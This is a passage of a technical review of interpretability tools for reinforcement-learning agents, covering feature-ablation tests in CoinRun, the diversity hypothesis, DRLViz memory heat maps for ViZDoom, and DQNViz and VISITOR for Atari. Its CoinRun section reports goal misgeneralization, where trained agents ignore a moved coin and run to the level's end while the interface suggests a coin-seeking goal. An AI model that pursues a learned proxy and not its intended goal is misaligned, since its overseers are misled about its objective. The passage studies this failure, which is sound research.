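An explanation of a frame can be convincing but wrong, so Hilton and colleagues tested their labels by editing the network by hand so that it could no longer use one feature. If the feature labelled "buzzsaw obstacle" is how the network detects buzzsaws, the edited agent should run into more buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. If the label is wrong, the agent should die in some other way or show no change.

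Write a feature's 32 channel weights as a vector $v$. The edit removes the part of the activations that lies along $v$ by multiplying them by the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^{2}}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged. Hilton and colleagues built this multiplication into the weights of the next convolutional layer, so the edited network has the same size and structure as the original.

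If a layer had only two channels, with activations (5, 2), and a feature lay entirely on the first, removing the feature would send (0, 2) to the next layer and leave the second channel unchanged. If the feature were instead a blend of the two channels with weights 0.8 and 0.6, removing it would send (0.84, −1.12) and change both channels. Each CoinRun feature lies almost entirely on one channel, so removing it is nearly the same as disconnecting that channel, which makes side effects less likely.

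Hilton and colleagues blinded one network to the buzzsaw feature and another to the feature for enemies moving left. They ran each on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed. They also ran the original network on 10,000 levels with invisible buzzsaws.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Multiple or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
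| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

After the buzzsaw edit, failures due to buzzsaws were 34 times as common, while failures due to enemies didn't increase. The agent therefore relied on the feature to avoid buzzsaws. The result also extends the original analysis, which found the features from attributions to the value function. Deaths depend on the policy, so in this case both outputs use the same detector.

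The edit produced only 39% of the increase in failures that hiding the buzzsaws did, so the network must have other ways of detecting them. Hilton and colleagues repeated the editing procedure but couldn't get beyond about 50% blindness without harming the agent's other abilities. The feature labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" in their larger set of 16 may be a second detector, but they don't report testing it. The experiment is good evidence that the interface's map doesn't show all the information the network has about buzzsaws, though a user could easily assume it does.

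The enemy edit had a less specific effect. Collisions with left-moving enemies rose from 0.16% to 4.69%, but collisions with right-moving enemies also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%. Hilton and colleagues note that enemies can change direction, so the network might miss an enemy moving left, which then turns and hits the agent while moving right. The feature may also respond a little to right-moving enemies, and the counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct. They report no test with invisible enemies, so we don't know what share of enemy detection the edit removed.

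Recent work on other networks gives more reason to make such edits. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features. They show that the situations in which a feature is active generally don't determine the effect of changing it. When they removed single features, gradient-based predictions got the direction of the effect right in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions based on how the features varied with behaviour. This supports the decision to choose CoinRun features by attribution, which uses gradients, instead of by activation alone. However, they tested models that respond to prompts, so their results can't confirm any particular label in a game.

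### Do varied levels make features readable?

All of these findings come from one layer of a network trained on an effectively unlimited number of levels. Hilton and colleagues noticed that layer 2b detects objects, and that CoinRun randomizes how those objects are arranged. This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data is diverse enough at that level.

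The argument for the "only if" half is that when levels hardly vary, a network can do well by memorizing landmarks, so it doesn't need to develop a detector that works for any buzzsaw anywhere. The "if" half is weaker because variety alone can't guarantee readable features. The varied objects also have to matter for the task, and Hilton and colleagues expect this half to hold only most of the time.

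They first trained an agent on a fixed set of 100 levels. Its value estimate rose smoothly through each episode, which suggests that the network had memorized how many steps were left, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. They then trained two networks for each of seven training set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels. Two researchers independently scored eight features from each network on whether the feature consistently responded to the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. The table gives both networks' scores and the average share of unseen levels that the two agents completed.

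| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Researcher 1, networks 1 and 2 | Researcher 2, networks 1 and 2 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 52.5%, 15% | 8.75%, 3.75% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 22.5%, 13.75% | 8.75%, 6.25% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 11.25%, 15% | 10%, 21.25% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 45%, 23.75% | 26.25%, 45% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 90%, 53.75% | 56.25%, 72.5% | 68.1% |
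| 30,000 | 98.8% | 75%, 90% | 90%, 83.75% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 91.25%, 96.25% | 70%, 77.5% | 83.8% |

Scores are at most 53% for networks trained on 1,000 levels or fewer, and at least 70% for those trained on 30,000 or more. However, as the number of training levels rose from 100 to 1,000, the mean score didn't improve, even though the agents got better at unseen levels.

The two researchers also scored the same network very differently. For the first one trained on 100 levels, one researcher scored the features at 52.5% and the other at 8.75%. The disagreements can't all be explained by one researcher being stricter, since at 10,000 levels researcher 1 scored the first network higher and researcher 2 scored the second higher. With only two raters, a difference of 10 or 20 points between neighbouring rows means very little.

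Hilton and colleagues admit several flaws. The scoring was subjective and noisy. Nobody told the researchers how many levels each network had trained on, but they could partly guess it from the smoothness of the value curve. They also stopped scoring once they thought the trend was clear, which made them more likely to find one. They call the results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

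Another problem is that the scoring rule lowers a feature's score if irrelevant background objects affect the value, and a network that has memorized its levels also relies on the background. Part of the link between readable features and good generalization may therefore come from the definition of "readable".

Two CoinRun studies from 2025 trained agents on few levels, in the range where this experiment found few readable features. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* compares attention maps from agents trained on ten levels for 1 million steps each. If the diversity hypothesis is right, these agents should have few features that a person could name, so their maps may be hard to interpret regardless of the method used. *Leveraging weights signals* trained 3,000 agents on 20 levels each, ran them on 500 unseen levels, and used the networks' weights to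 predict how well they would generalize. This avoids subjective scoring but doesn't measure whether anyone can understand the features. Neither study confirms or refutes the hypothesis.

### The coin that the agent ignores

CoinRun randomizes its level layouts, but OpenAI always placed the coin at the far right, so an agent that looks for coins behaves the same as one that only runs right.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on ordinary levels of the newer CoinRun and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. The team found the same behaviour when they ran the network published with *Understanding RL Vision*.

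The image patches in that network's interface show that the "coin" feature responds to coins in ordinary levels, and the attribution shows that this response raises the value there. Neither shows where the agent will go when the coin is somewhere else, so they are not enough to conclude that the agent is trying to get the coin, though a user could easily do so.

Langosco and colleagues also tested their own agent's value function on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. When they applied the CoinRun interface's tools to levels where the coin had been moved, the coin generally received no positive attribution. Several features responded to coins mixed with other things, such as buzzsaws or coloured ground, but none seemed to detect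 coins regardless of their surroundings.

The comparison between the two sets of features isn't entirely fair. The modified levels came from the newer version of the game, which doesn't paint the velocity squares that the published network was trained with, so more than the coin changed. The team also chose a new set of features from the modified levels, so a coin feature with a weaker effect on the value could have dropped out of the set while still being present in the network. Measuring the attribution of the original features on the modified levels would test this directly.

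The value function can also be a poor guide to the policy. In another test, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The value was highest just before the wall, yet the agent kept running right and went through it in all 114 cases. An attribution map for the value would have highlighted the wall as the goal, when the policy was to move right.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) found a related difference in agents with separate policy and value networks. Compared with a shared network, the value network held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the policy network held 20% less. These figures don't apply directly to the CoinRun network, where the policy and value share most of their layers. In agents with separate networks,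 though, a map of the value function may show memorized details of a level that have little to do with how the agent chooses actions.

Scores alone wouldn't have revealed the problem either. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about the same failure, a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, which looks like moderate success. A program that chose randomly among three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in its path. The agent's small advantage could easily come from avoiding monsters and lava.

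More varied training largely fixes the behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much better when it was placed randomly in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere in new levels.

Removing the coin feature and testing on ordinary levels would probably not have exposed the misleading label. An agent that ignores coins finishes those levels by running right, so it would do about as well after the edit, but so might an agent that looks for coins, if it could use the end wall instead. The buzzsaw test worked because buzzsaws appear in many places and the agent dies if it doesn't avoid them. A comparable test for the coin would need levels where the coin and the end wall are far apart.

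## ViZDoom: reading an agent's memory from a dense heat map

Unlike the CoinRun network, the ViZDoom agent has a hidden state, so it may act on something it saw 200 steps earlier. DRLViz shows the whole hidden state over an episode as a heat map and offers several ways to reduce the map to the few rows that seem to matter.

### Four items in a fixed order

Beeching, Wolf and colleagues (2019) introduced the task in *Deep Reinforcement Learning on a Budget* as a stand-in for household robotics. The agent starts at a random point in a small maze and has to collect a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue soul-sphere, in that order. It receives a reward of 0.5 for each correct item. If it picks up a wrong one, it loses 0.25 and the episode ends. Each game step also subtracts 0.0001, up to 0.21 in total. An episode lasts up to 2,100 game steps, but the agent chooses an action only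 once every four steps, so it makes at most 525 decisions. DRLViz shows one time step per decision.

As in CoinRun, each episode has a new layout. Beeching and colleagues wanted to test whether an agent would explore efficiently, learn the order, and store the locations of items it found before their turn. Storing locations isn't necessary, since the agent could search the maze again for each item. The average return of agents of this design, adjusted for the number of items, was 0.910 on the 256 training mazes and 0.861 on 64 new ones, which Beeching and colleagues consider near optimal. With eight items instead of four, the adjusted average on new mazes was 0.083.

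They had already seen signs of memory in a related task, where a coloured totem shows whether the agent should collect red or green items. In one episode, many elements of the hidden state switched on or off at step 21, when the totem first came into view. Beeching and colleagues call these elements flags. A static picture was enough to notice many flags changing together, but finding a single flag among 128 rows takes more searching.

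### The heat map and the views around it

The heat map has one column for each time step and one row for each element of the hidden state, which gives up to 67,200 cells. Values run from −1 to 1. Negative values are blue, positive ones are orange and values near zero are grey, so a flag would appear as a row that changes colour and stays that way.

The slider updates the game image, the action probabilities and a map of the agent's path, on which coloured circles mark the items in view. A t-SNE projection shows the hidden states, with the current state in red. The area below the heat map contains a chart of the action probabilities over time and a set of derived metrics, such as the agent's health, whether an item is in view and how much the agent is turning. Users can also switch on a saliency map over the game image.

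The user can select steps in several views. Dragging across the heat map selects an interval. Dragging over a corner of the path map keeps only the columns for steps when the agent was in that corner, even if they are hundreds of steps apart. Drawing a loop around dots in the projection keeps only the columns for steps with similar hidden states.

Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) tried a heat map of hidden states in an early prototype of *LSTMVis*, a tool for networks that read text, but dropped it. They found that it scaled poorly, that colour shows a quantity less effectively than position does, and that it draws attention to neighbouring rows although the order of the rows is arbitrary. In their final design, each element of the hidden state is a line on a shared graph. The user picks a stretch of text and a threshold, and the tool finds the elements that stay above the threshold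 throughout that stretch.

Line plots also have a limit, because the lines overlap. Strobelt and colleagues say that more than 500 elements become hard to analyse as a whole, and *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) criticizes a similar line-based design as unsuitable for hundreds or thousands of them. A heat map keeps each row separate. The order of the rows is meaningless, so DRLViz lets the user change it.

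### Four rules for reordering the rows

Write $h_{t,i}$ for the value of element $i$ at step $t$. Jaunet and colleagues define the first three rules over $n$ steps, which can be a whole episode or a selected interval:

$$\text{activation}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{n} |h_{t,i}| \qquad \text{change}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{n-1} |h_{t,i} - h_{t+1,i}| \qquad \text{stable}_i = \frac{1}{\text{change}_i}$$

The remaining rule, "similar", compares an element's average over the episode with its average over a selected interval $I$ of $k$ steps. They print it with mismatched indices, but their description implies

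$$\text{similar}_i = \left|\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_{t,i} - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t \in I} h_{t,i} \,\right|$$

Despite its name, this rule ranks the elements that differ most first. Elsewhere in the paper, Jaunet and colleagues describe it as a way to see elements that stay constant during an interval, but the formula doesn't measure constancy.

The rules can give very different orders. Take four invented elements over six steps, with the last three steps selected for the "similar" rule:

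| Element | Values | Activation | Change | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 0.9 at every step | 5.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag | 0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Flickering | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.17 |
| Unused | 0 at every step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only "similar" puts the flag first. "Stable" ranks the element that is always on and the one that is never used highest. If the user applies "stable" to only the last three steps, the flag ties with both, and the user can tell the three apart only by colour.

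Jaunet and colleagues describe "activation" as ranking the elements most involved in decisions. They argue that common training methods make it very unlikely for an unused element to have high values. But an element that stays at 0.9 all episode can't explain why the agent turned left at one moment and right at another. Ranking elements by gradient instead, much as CoinRun's attribution maps do, would show how strongly each one affects the chosen action. Jaunet and colleagues preferred activations because they wanted to study the whole episode rather than short stretches of it, and they thought showing gradients as well would make the tool hard to use.

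### Laying a metric over the memory

The user can drag the derived metrics up over the heat map to look for rows that change with them. Jaunet and colleagues demonstrate this on a different agent, which has 512 elements in its hidden state and plays a simpler game where it has to collect health packs and avoid vials of poison to stay alive. In the episode they examined, fewer than 50 elements were highly active, and some of these were active only when a health pack was in view. During one interval of five steps, a pack was in view, but those elements were inactive and the saliency map didn't highlight the pack. Jaunet and colleagues suggest that the agent hadn't perceived it.

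With so many rows, some will match a metric by chance. If an unrelated row had a 1% chance of seeming to follow a given metric, a user would find about one false match among 128 rows and five among 512. The tool offers several metrics, which creates more chances for false matches.

Another example works backwards from the agent's death. The agent had picked up three vials of poison, and the "similar" rule brought up a row that turned blue when the agent picked up poison, then faded back to orange. Jaunet and colleagues read the row as the agent's record of its health, which the network never receives as an input. The row didn't turn blue for the second-last vial. In the replay, the agent tried to avoid this vial but hit it after it had left the field of view, so they suggest that the agent's memory recorded the vial as avoided.

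The missing change is equally consistent with a row that responds to poison seen at close range and has nothing to do with health. One could check by comparing the row with the true health, which the simulator records. A row that tracked health should also change when health falls by 8 every eight steps and when it rises by 20 with each pack.

### The ambiguity metric

One derived metric, "decision ambiguity", is meant to show when the agent is unsure what to do. It is one minus the variance of the action probabilities. If all the actions are equally probable, the variance is 0 and the ambiguity is 1. Jaunet and colleagues state that the variance lies between 0 and 1 because the probabilities add up to 1, and they give the metric the same range, from 0 ("sure") to 1 ("unsure").

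The true range is much narrower. For $m$ actions with probabilities $p_a$, the average probability is $1/m$ and the variance is

$$V = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\left(p_a - \frac{1}{m}\right)^2$$

The variance is largest when one action has all the probability. With $m$ actions, this maximum is $(m-1)/m^2$. For five actions it is 0.16, so the ambiguity never falls below 0.84. Dividing the variance by 0.16 before subtracting it from one would restore the intended range.

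| Probabilities of the five actions | Variance | Ambiguity as defined | Ambiguity after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.625 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On an axis from 0 to 1, the unscaled curve would stay in the top sixth of the chart, and a user who read the numbers literally would think a completely certain agent was very unsure. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the values, so comparisons within an episode are still valid. For example, Jaunet and colleagues' finding that ambiguity was higher at dead ends holds even if the scale was wrong.

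### Three experts, three ways in

Jaunet and colleagues tested DRLViz with three experienced researchers from two laboratories. Each watched a 10-minute demonstration on the health-pack game, then explored recordings of the four-item agent for 35 minutes while thinking aloud. A questionnaire and a discussion followed. Expert 1 had designed the agent and the task and was the main collaborator on the design of DRLViz.

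Expert 1 selected the interval between the agent collecting the health pack and collecting the soul-sphere, reordered the rows by change, and replayed it. Two rows turned blue four steps before the agent picked up the health pack, stayed blue until it collected the soul-sphere, and were grey for the rest of the episode. The "change" rule puts such steady rows last, so the ranking can't have brought them to the top. He thought they recorded that the agent had collected the health pack and should look for the soul-sphere next. But a record of the pickup shouldn't appear four steps before it, so the rows may instead reflect that the agent was committed to a health pack within reach.

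He then saw in the chart of action probabilities that the agent had repeated one action for almost 15 steps. The replay showed it turning right in a dead end until it faced the other way. A similar stretch elsewhere in the episode took place in the same dead end. He concluded that the agent hadn't stored the dead end in its memory, although it might instead have stored it and failed to use it.

Expert 2 began by reordering the rows by stability. He found a row that became active when the agent first saw the health pack and stayed active until it had collected both the pack and the red armour. He read this row as a flag for having seen the pack. He then turned to the saliency maps. In one episode, the agent came across the soul-sphere too early, before it had the red armour. The saliency map didn't highlight the sphere and the memory didn't visibly change, so he first thought the agent had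 failed to perceive it. When the agent came across the sphere again after collecting the other three items, the map highlighted it and the memory changed. He concluded that the agent had deliberately ignored it the first time.

A single early encounter isn't enough to tell whether the agent ignored the sphere or failed to notice it. Touching the sphere too early ends the episode, so one could place it directly in the agent's path and see whether the agent steers around it.

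Expert 3 started with the projection and drew a loop around a cluster of dots. The dots were consecutive steps, from the start of the episode until the green armour came into view, and he took them to represent the goal of collecting the first item. But the network computes each hidden state from the one before, so consecutive states tend to be similar, and a continuous stretch of play could form a cluster even without a common goal. Beeching and colleagues had stronger evidence that clusters can reflect goals in the totem task, where they projected 2,000 hidden states from 100 episodes and found three groups, one for exploring, one for collecting red items and one for collecting green items.

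### The row that changed its meaning

Expert 3 then reordered the cluster by stability and found a row that was blue until the green armour came into view and orange for the rest of the episode. This pattern suggested that the row showed whether the agent had seen the green armour, but he investigated further before drawing a conclusion.

DRLViz keeps the chosen row order when the user opens another episode, so he could find the same row again. In the next episode, the row began grey instead of blue. He replayed the start and saw no armour in view, whereas the first episode had started with the red armour in view. In another episode, the green armour was in view from the beginning and the row was orange throughout. He now concluded that the row recorded whether the agent had seen either armour. But the row stayed orange after the agent had collected the green armour and had the red one in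 view, so he added that it also recorded whether the agent had collected the green armour.

| Situation | Colour of the row |
|---|---|
| No armour seen yet | Grey |
| Red armour seen, green armour not yet seen | Blue |
| Green armour in view | Orange |
| Green armour collected, red armour in view | Orange |

A simpler reading fits all of these observations. The row could be grey until the agent sees an armour, blue if it has seen only the red one, and orange once it has seen the green one. His first reading of the orange would then have been right, and the blue would have shown something else that he couldn't recognize from one episode. Either way, the sign of the value mattered, because a display of absolute values would have shown the blue and orange stretches in the same colour.

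These readings differed in the variety of starting positions they covered, and opening only a few of the 20 recorded episodes was enough to overturn the first reading. The flags that Experts 1 and 2 found may be just as incomplete, since Jaunet and colleagues don't report that either expert followed a row into other episodes in this way.

### What the three sessions can establish

All three experts concluded that the agent looked for one item at a time and remembered which items it had collected, but not where it had seen the others. If they are right, the agent did well without one of the abilities the task was meant to test. Their evidence is the repeated dead end, the ignored soul-sphere and a few rows that behaved like flags. A direct test would compare how quickly the agent reaches items it has already passed and items at the same distance that it has never seen.

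Jaunet and colleagues say that DRLViz can't confirm or refute such findings, and that they are hypotheses to study by other means, such as statistics. Strobelt and colleagues say the same of LSTMVis and describe one such follow-up. Patterns in LSTMVis had led them to suspect that a language network separates noun phrases from verb phrases, so they computed the pattern of active elements for every such phrase in a labelled collection and found that the two kinds formed separate groups. The simulator's records would allow the same kind of check for Expert 3's row, by tabulating the row's value at every step of all 20 episodes against the armour the agent had seen by then.

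The sessions show that specialists can form specific, testable hypotheses about an unlabelled memory in 35 minutes. They don't show that DRLViz is better than the videos and printouts such researchers already used, because nobody did the same task with those. They also don't show how often the hypotheses are right, because nobody knew the correct answers in advance. The agreement between the experts is weaker evidence than it seems, because Expert 1 knew what his own task required and had helped to shape the tool around questions he wanted to ask. A task with a fixed order also makes it easy to conclude that the agent takes one item at a time.

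Three people are more informative about usability, at least for common problems. All three experts found the zoom on the memory unintuitive because they lost sight of the rows they wanted to focus on. If only a third of users had this difficulty, the chance of all three experts having it would be about 4%. But a problem that affects one user in five has a 51% chance of affecting none of the three.

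The other complaints were mostly about the density of the display. Expert 3 felt "overwhelmed at first" but soon got used to it, while Experts 1 and 2 called the tool easy to use. Expert 2 found it hard to understand how the reordering rules worked, and Expert 3 didn't see the use of an extra option that orders the rows by a one-dimensional t-SNE projection. Experts 2 and 3 said they chose "stable" because it highlights elements that differ from the rest and should correspond to the selected interval, but that reason fits the "similar" rule at least as well. Expert 3 suggested ordering the rows by a derived metric instead, so that a user could ask for the rows that react when a health pack comes into view without knowing any formula.

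All three rated the projection as the most useful view, even though it hides the 128 separate values that take up most of the space in DRLViz. Strobelt and colleagues, however, found that projections did little to reveal interpretable patterns in their large text datasets. Scale may explain the difference, since a projection of one episode has at most 525 dots and gets crowded as episodes are added.

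### Running out of pixels

Jaunet and colleagues designed the interface for a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screen, which the heat map shares with the other views. They put the heat map's limit at about 1,200 steps and 800 or 1,000 elements, depending on the version of the paper. Beyond that, each cell is smaller than a pixel. If the map is 1,200 pixels wide and 800 high, a full episode of the four-item agent has cells about 2.3 pixels wide and 6 high. With the 512-number memory, the cells are 1.6 pixels high.

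Past the limit, several cells share a pixel, and the software must combine their values. Averaging is risky because positive and negative values can cancel. An element that alternates between 0.8 and −0.8 averages to zero and appears grey, just like an element that the network never uses.

Jaunet and colleagues propose combining steps into a more compact timeline or lining up the record around events such as item pickups. If the map showed only the four pickups and the 20 steps before and after each, it would need at most 164 columns instead of 525. The user would then miss the steps in between, which could easily include Expert 1's dead end. Expert 3 suggested a horizontal zoom that shows fewer steps, and Expert 1 wanted to zoom in both directions at once so that the cells stay square.

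Another way to save space is to remove rows automatically. Strobelt and colleagues tried this with dimensionality reduction and pruning, but left it out of LSTMVis because the results lost their connection to the original data and users found them harder to interpret.

### Removing half the memory

If many rows are unnecessary, a display could omit them, and the network might not need them either. To test this, Jaunet and colleagues used masks to set some of the 512 elements in the health-pack agent's hidden state to zero before each decision, without retraining the agent. One mask kept the 256 most active elements, and another kept only the 12 they had identified with DRLViz. The table gives averages over 100 episodes, each capped at 525 steps.

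| Elements kept | Steps survived | Health packs collected | Poison vials collected | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 503.98 | 37.56 | 4.28 | 81.47 |
| 256 most active | 493.92 | 37.88 | 4.66 | 81.61 |
| 12 identified with DRLViz | 462.27 | 34.38 | 4.91 | 78.04 |

Without half of its memory, the agent survived 2% fewer steps and collected slightly more health packs. Jaunet and colleagues suggest that at least 256 memory elements are not essential. They don't report how much the results varied between episodes, so a difference of ten steps could be chance. Even so, a user could probably hide half the rows of this agent's heat map and still see most of what the agent needs to play.

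The result for the 12 elements is more striking, since the agent kept 92% of its survival time with 2% of its memory. If the agent did much worse with 12 randomly chosen elements, that would be good evidence that DRLViz helps people find the important rows, but Jaunet and colleagues report no such comparison.

The test also doesn't separate the effect of memory from that of the current image. Everything the agent sees passes through the hidden state before it affects the action, so the 12 elements may have done well because they pass on the current image, whether or not they store anything about the past. Clearing the previous hidden state before every step, while leaving the new image intact, would show how much the agent depends on memory.

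The averages also don't show how the agent's play changed. With only 12 elements, it ran in circles and bumped into walls that it could have avoided with its full memory. Jaunet and colleagues noticed this when they loaded the new episodes into DRLViz, where the metrics for turning and ambiguity stayed high throughout.

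## Atari: from one agent's replays to maps of many episodes

DRLViz shows one episode at a time, so an expert who wanted to test an interpretation had to open other recordings one by one. Two tools for Atari games show many episodes together. DQNViz tracks one Breakout agent throughout training and draws each episode as a line. VISITOR places the steps of many episodes, from several agents, on one projection.

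### Breakout at four levels of detail

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at six rows of bricks. Bricks in the bottom two rows are worth 1 point, those in the middle two rows 4 points, and those in the top two rows 7 points. The player has five lives and loses one whenever the ball gets past the paddle. A high-scoring strategy is to dig a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around above them and keeps hitting the top rows.

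Wang, Gou and colleagues (2019) studied a deep Q-network (DQN) playing Breakout in *DQNViz*. The network takes the last four screens as input and predicts how much discounted reward will follow each action, called the action's Q-value, rather than outputting a policy. The four actions are staying put, firing the ball, moving left and moving right. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, except on a small share of steps when the program substitutes a random action.

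A patent describing DQNViz, *Method, system, and computer program product for implementing reinforcement learning* (2023), reports a training run of 200 epochs, each with 250,000 training steps and 25,000 test steps in which the network didn't change. For every test step, the system saved the screen, the action, the reward, the Q-value and four other items, including whether the action was random. The 5 million test steps would take 93 hours to watch at 15 steps per second. DQNViz provides four levels of detail to help the user find the few important steps.

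| Level | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Whole training run | Line charts of measures such as average reward per game, and the changing mix of actions and rewards |
| Epoch | The mix of actions and rewards in one epoch's test steps, game by game |
| Trajectory | One line per episode, tracing the paddle's position over time |
| Segment | The parts of the screen that most activate each of the network's 160 pattern detectors during a selected stretch of play |

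In one training run, the mix of rewards in epoch 37 departed from the general trend, and that epoch's trajectories showed the agent repeatedly hesitating or staying still. The mix had improved again by epoch 38, so a user who checked only the finished agent would have missed the lapse.

The trajectory view took several attempts to design. A row of coloured dots, one per action, didn't show how the paddle moved, and spirals were hard to pack together because episodes differ in length. The final design plots the paddle's distance from the right wall against time, and the user can squeeze the line horizontally to fit a long episode on the screen. Colours show the action at each step, because position alone doesn't show whether the agent is resting the paddle at the left wall or still pushing it against the wall. Bars behind the line mark random actions, rewards and lost lives, and clicking the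 line plays the video.

At the segment level, the user can compare what one detector responds to in different stretches of play. During a digging segment, one detector in the second layer responded to the tunnel at the top left. In another segment from the same epoch, it responded to the ball. A label based on only one of these segments would not have fit the other. The ViZDoom expert had the same problem when the "armour" row changed its meaning in the next episode.

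### Searching for recurring movements

To find recurring movements, DQNViz cuts the episodes into segments of, for example, 100 steps and groups those in which the paddle's line has a similar shape. It compares the lines using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses parts of them to find the best match, so two sweeps across the screen count as similar even if one is slower. The groups appear as a branching tree, and selecting a branch highlights its segments in the trajectory view.

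Once users recognize a pattern, they can define it with a regular expression, a formula for searching text. This works because DQNViz treats an episode's actions as one string of digits and its rewards as another. In the expressions below, a plus sign means "one or more", an asterisk means "any number, including none", and {5,} means "at least five times".

| Pattern | Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
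| Repeating | `0{30,}` | Stays put for at least 30 steps |
| Hesitating | `(20*30*){5,}` | Moves left and then right at least five times, perhaps pausing in between |
| Digging | `10+10+40+40+70+70+` | Hits two bricks in the bottom rows, two in the middle and two at the top, in that order |
| Bouncing | `(70+){5,}` | Hits the top two rows at least five times in succession |

The reward string 1001040040700700, for example, counts as digging. But the expression checks only points, so it would also match six hits in six different columns. It could also miss a real tunnel that started where a bottom brick was already gone. The patent suggests a looser version that needs only one hit in the bottom rows and one at the top, so a count of "digging" depends partly on how strictly the user defined it.

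DQNViz can search every epoch for a pattern and plot how often it occurs. Bouncing became more common as training went on, as one would expect if the agent was learning to use tunnels. In an episode from epoch 120, digging led straight into bouncing. The Q-value rose as the tunnel got deeper, then fell once the ball was bouncing above the bricks. It fell because the Q-value estimates the reward still to come, and the ball was using up the most valuable bricks.

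### From a stuck paddle to a rule for random actions

In the trajectory view, Wang and colleagues saw that random actions could both help and harm the agent. Some ended a long spell of hesitating, while others interrupted a move towards the ball and made the agent lose a life. This led them to ask whether a trained agent needs random actions at all.

They set the rate of random actions, normally 5% in test play, to zero. The agent played well for about 1,080 steps, lost a life, and then stayed in place for roughly 15,000 steps. The replay showed no ball on the screen, because the agent hadn't fired a new one. A DQN that receives the same four screens makes the same choice every time, so without a random action the agent couldn't get unstuck.

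Wang and colleagues then wrote a rule that added a random action only when the agent seemed stuck. The rule applied if the agent had gone 20 steps without a reward while repeating one action or a pattern of up to seven steps. This broke up the short repetitions, but the agent fell into a loop of about 50 steps, moving the paddle back and forth while the ball retraced the same path. They found the loop by zooming in on the trajectory and playing the video. Shortening the 20-step window to 10 steps didn't help. When they lengthened it to 100 steps and searched for patterns of up to 50 steps, the agent stopped getting trapped.

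The table gives averages over ten runs of 25,000 steps. The last column divides the points by the number of games.

| When random actions occur | Random actions | Games | Total points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On 5% of steps | 1,269.4 | 16.6 | 4,198.6 | 253 |
| When the rule detects a repeated pattern | 503 | 11.4 | 4,899.2 | 430 |
| On 2% of steps | 492.1 | 9.9 | 3,780.8 | 382 |

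With the rule, the agent scored 17% more points than at the 5% rate, using 40% as many random actions. At the 2% rate, it took about as many random actions as with the rule but scored far fewer points, so the timing of random actions seems to matter. The agent scored more per game at 2% than at 5% but less overall, possibly because it spent more time stuck.

Wang and colleagues present the rule as a way to improve training, but all three rows come from an already trained agent. They changed only how it acted in test play, so the comparison doesn't show whether the rule would help a network learn. They also set the 50-step limit after watching this agent get stuck, and another agent could easily fall into a longer loop.

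DQNViz is also hard to apply to other games. Its trajectory view works because the paddle moves in one dimension, which leaves the other axis free for time. Metz and colleagues point out that DQNViz supports only one-dimensional movement and a discrete set of actions. Saldanha and colleagues (2019) describe it in *ReLVis* as specialized to a single environment. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the player moves through a maze, an analyst could still search the string of actions but would need another way to see the movements.

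### One map for many episodes

Arranging game states by similarity avoids this restriction, because the designer doesn't need to know what moves or in which direction. An early tool in *Graying the Black Box* (Zahavy et al., 2016) showed a t-SNE projection of Breakout states next to the screen for the selected state. Metz and colleagues thought such projections lacked the interactions that analysts need, and built VISITOR to provide them.

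VISITOR uses UMAP to compute a single projection for all recorded episodes, including those from different agents and stages of training. A given position therefore means the same thing whichever agent reached it. The user can switch between four versions of the map.

In the state view, each dot is one time step, and lines join the steps of an episode in order. The user can colour the dots by action, reward or predicted value, and click a dot to open its frame. With dozens of episodes the dots would cover one another, so the zoomed-out map shows only their density. As the user zooms in, the paths, the individual dots and finally thumbnails of the game appear. An algorithm also proposes clusters and outlines each one, and any label the user gives a cluster appears in the other views too.

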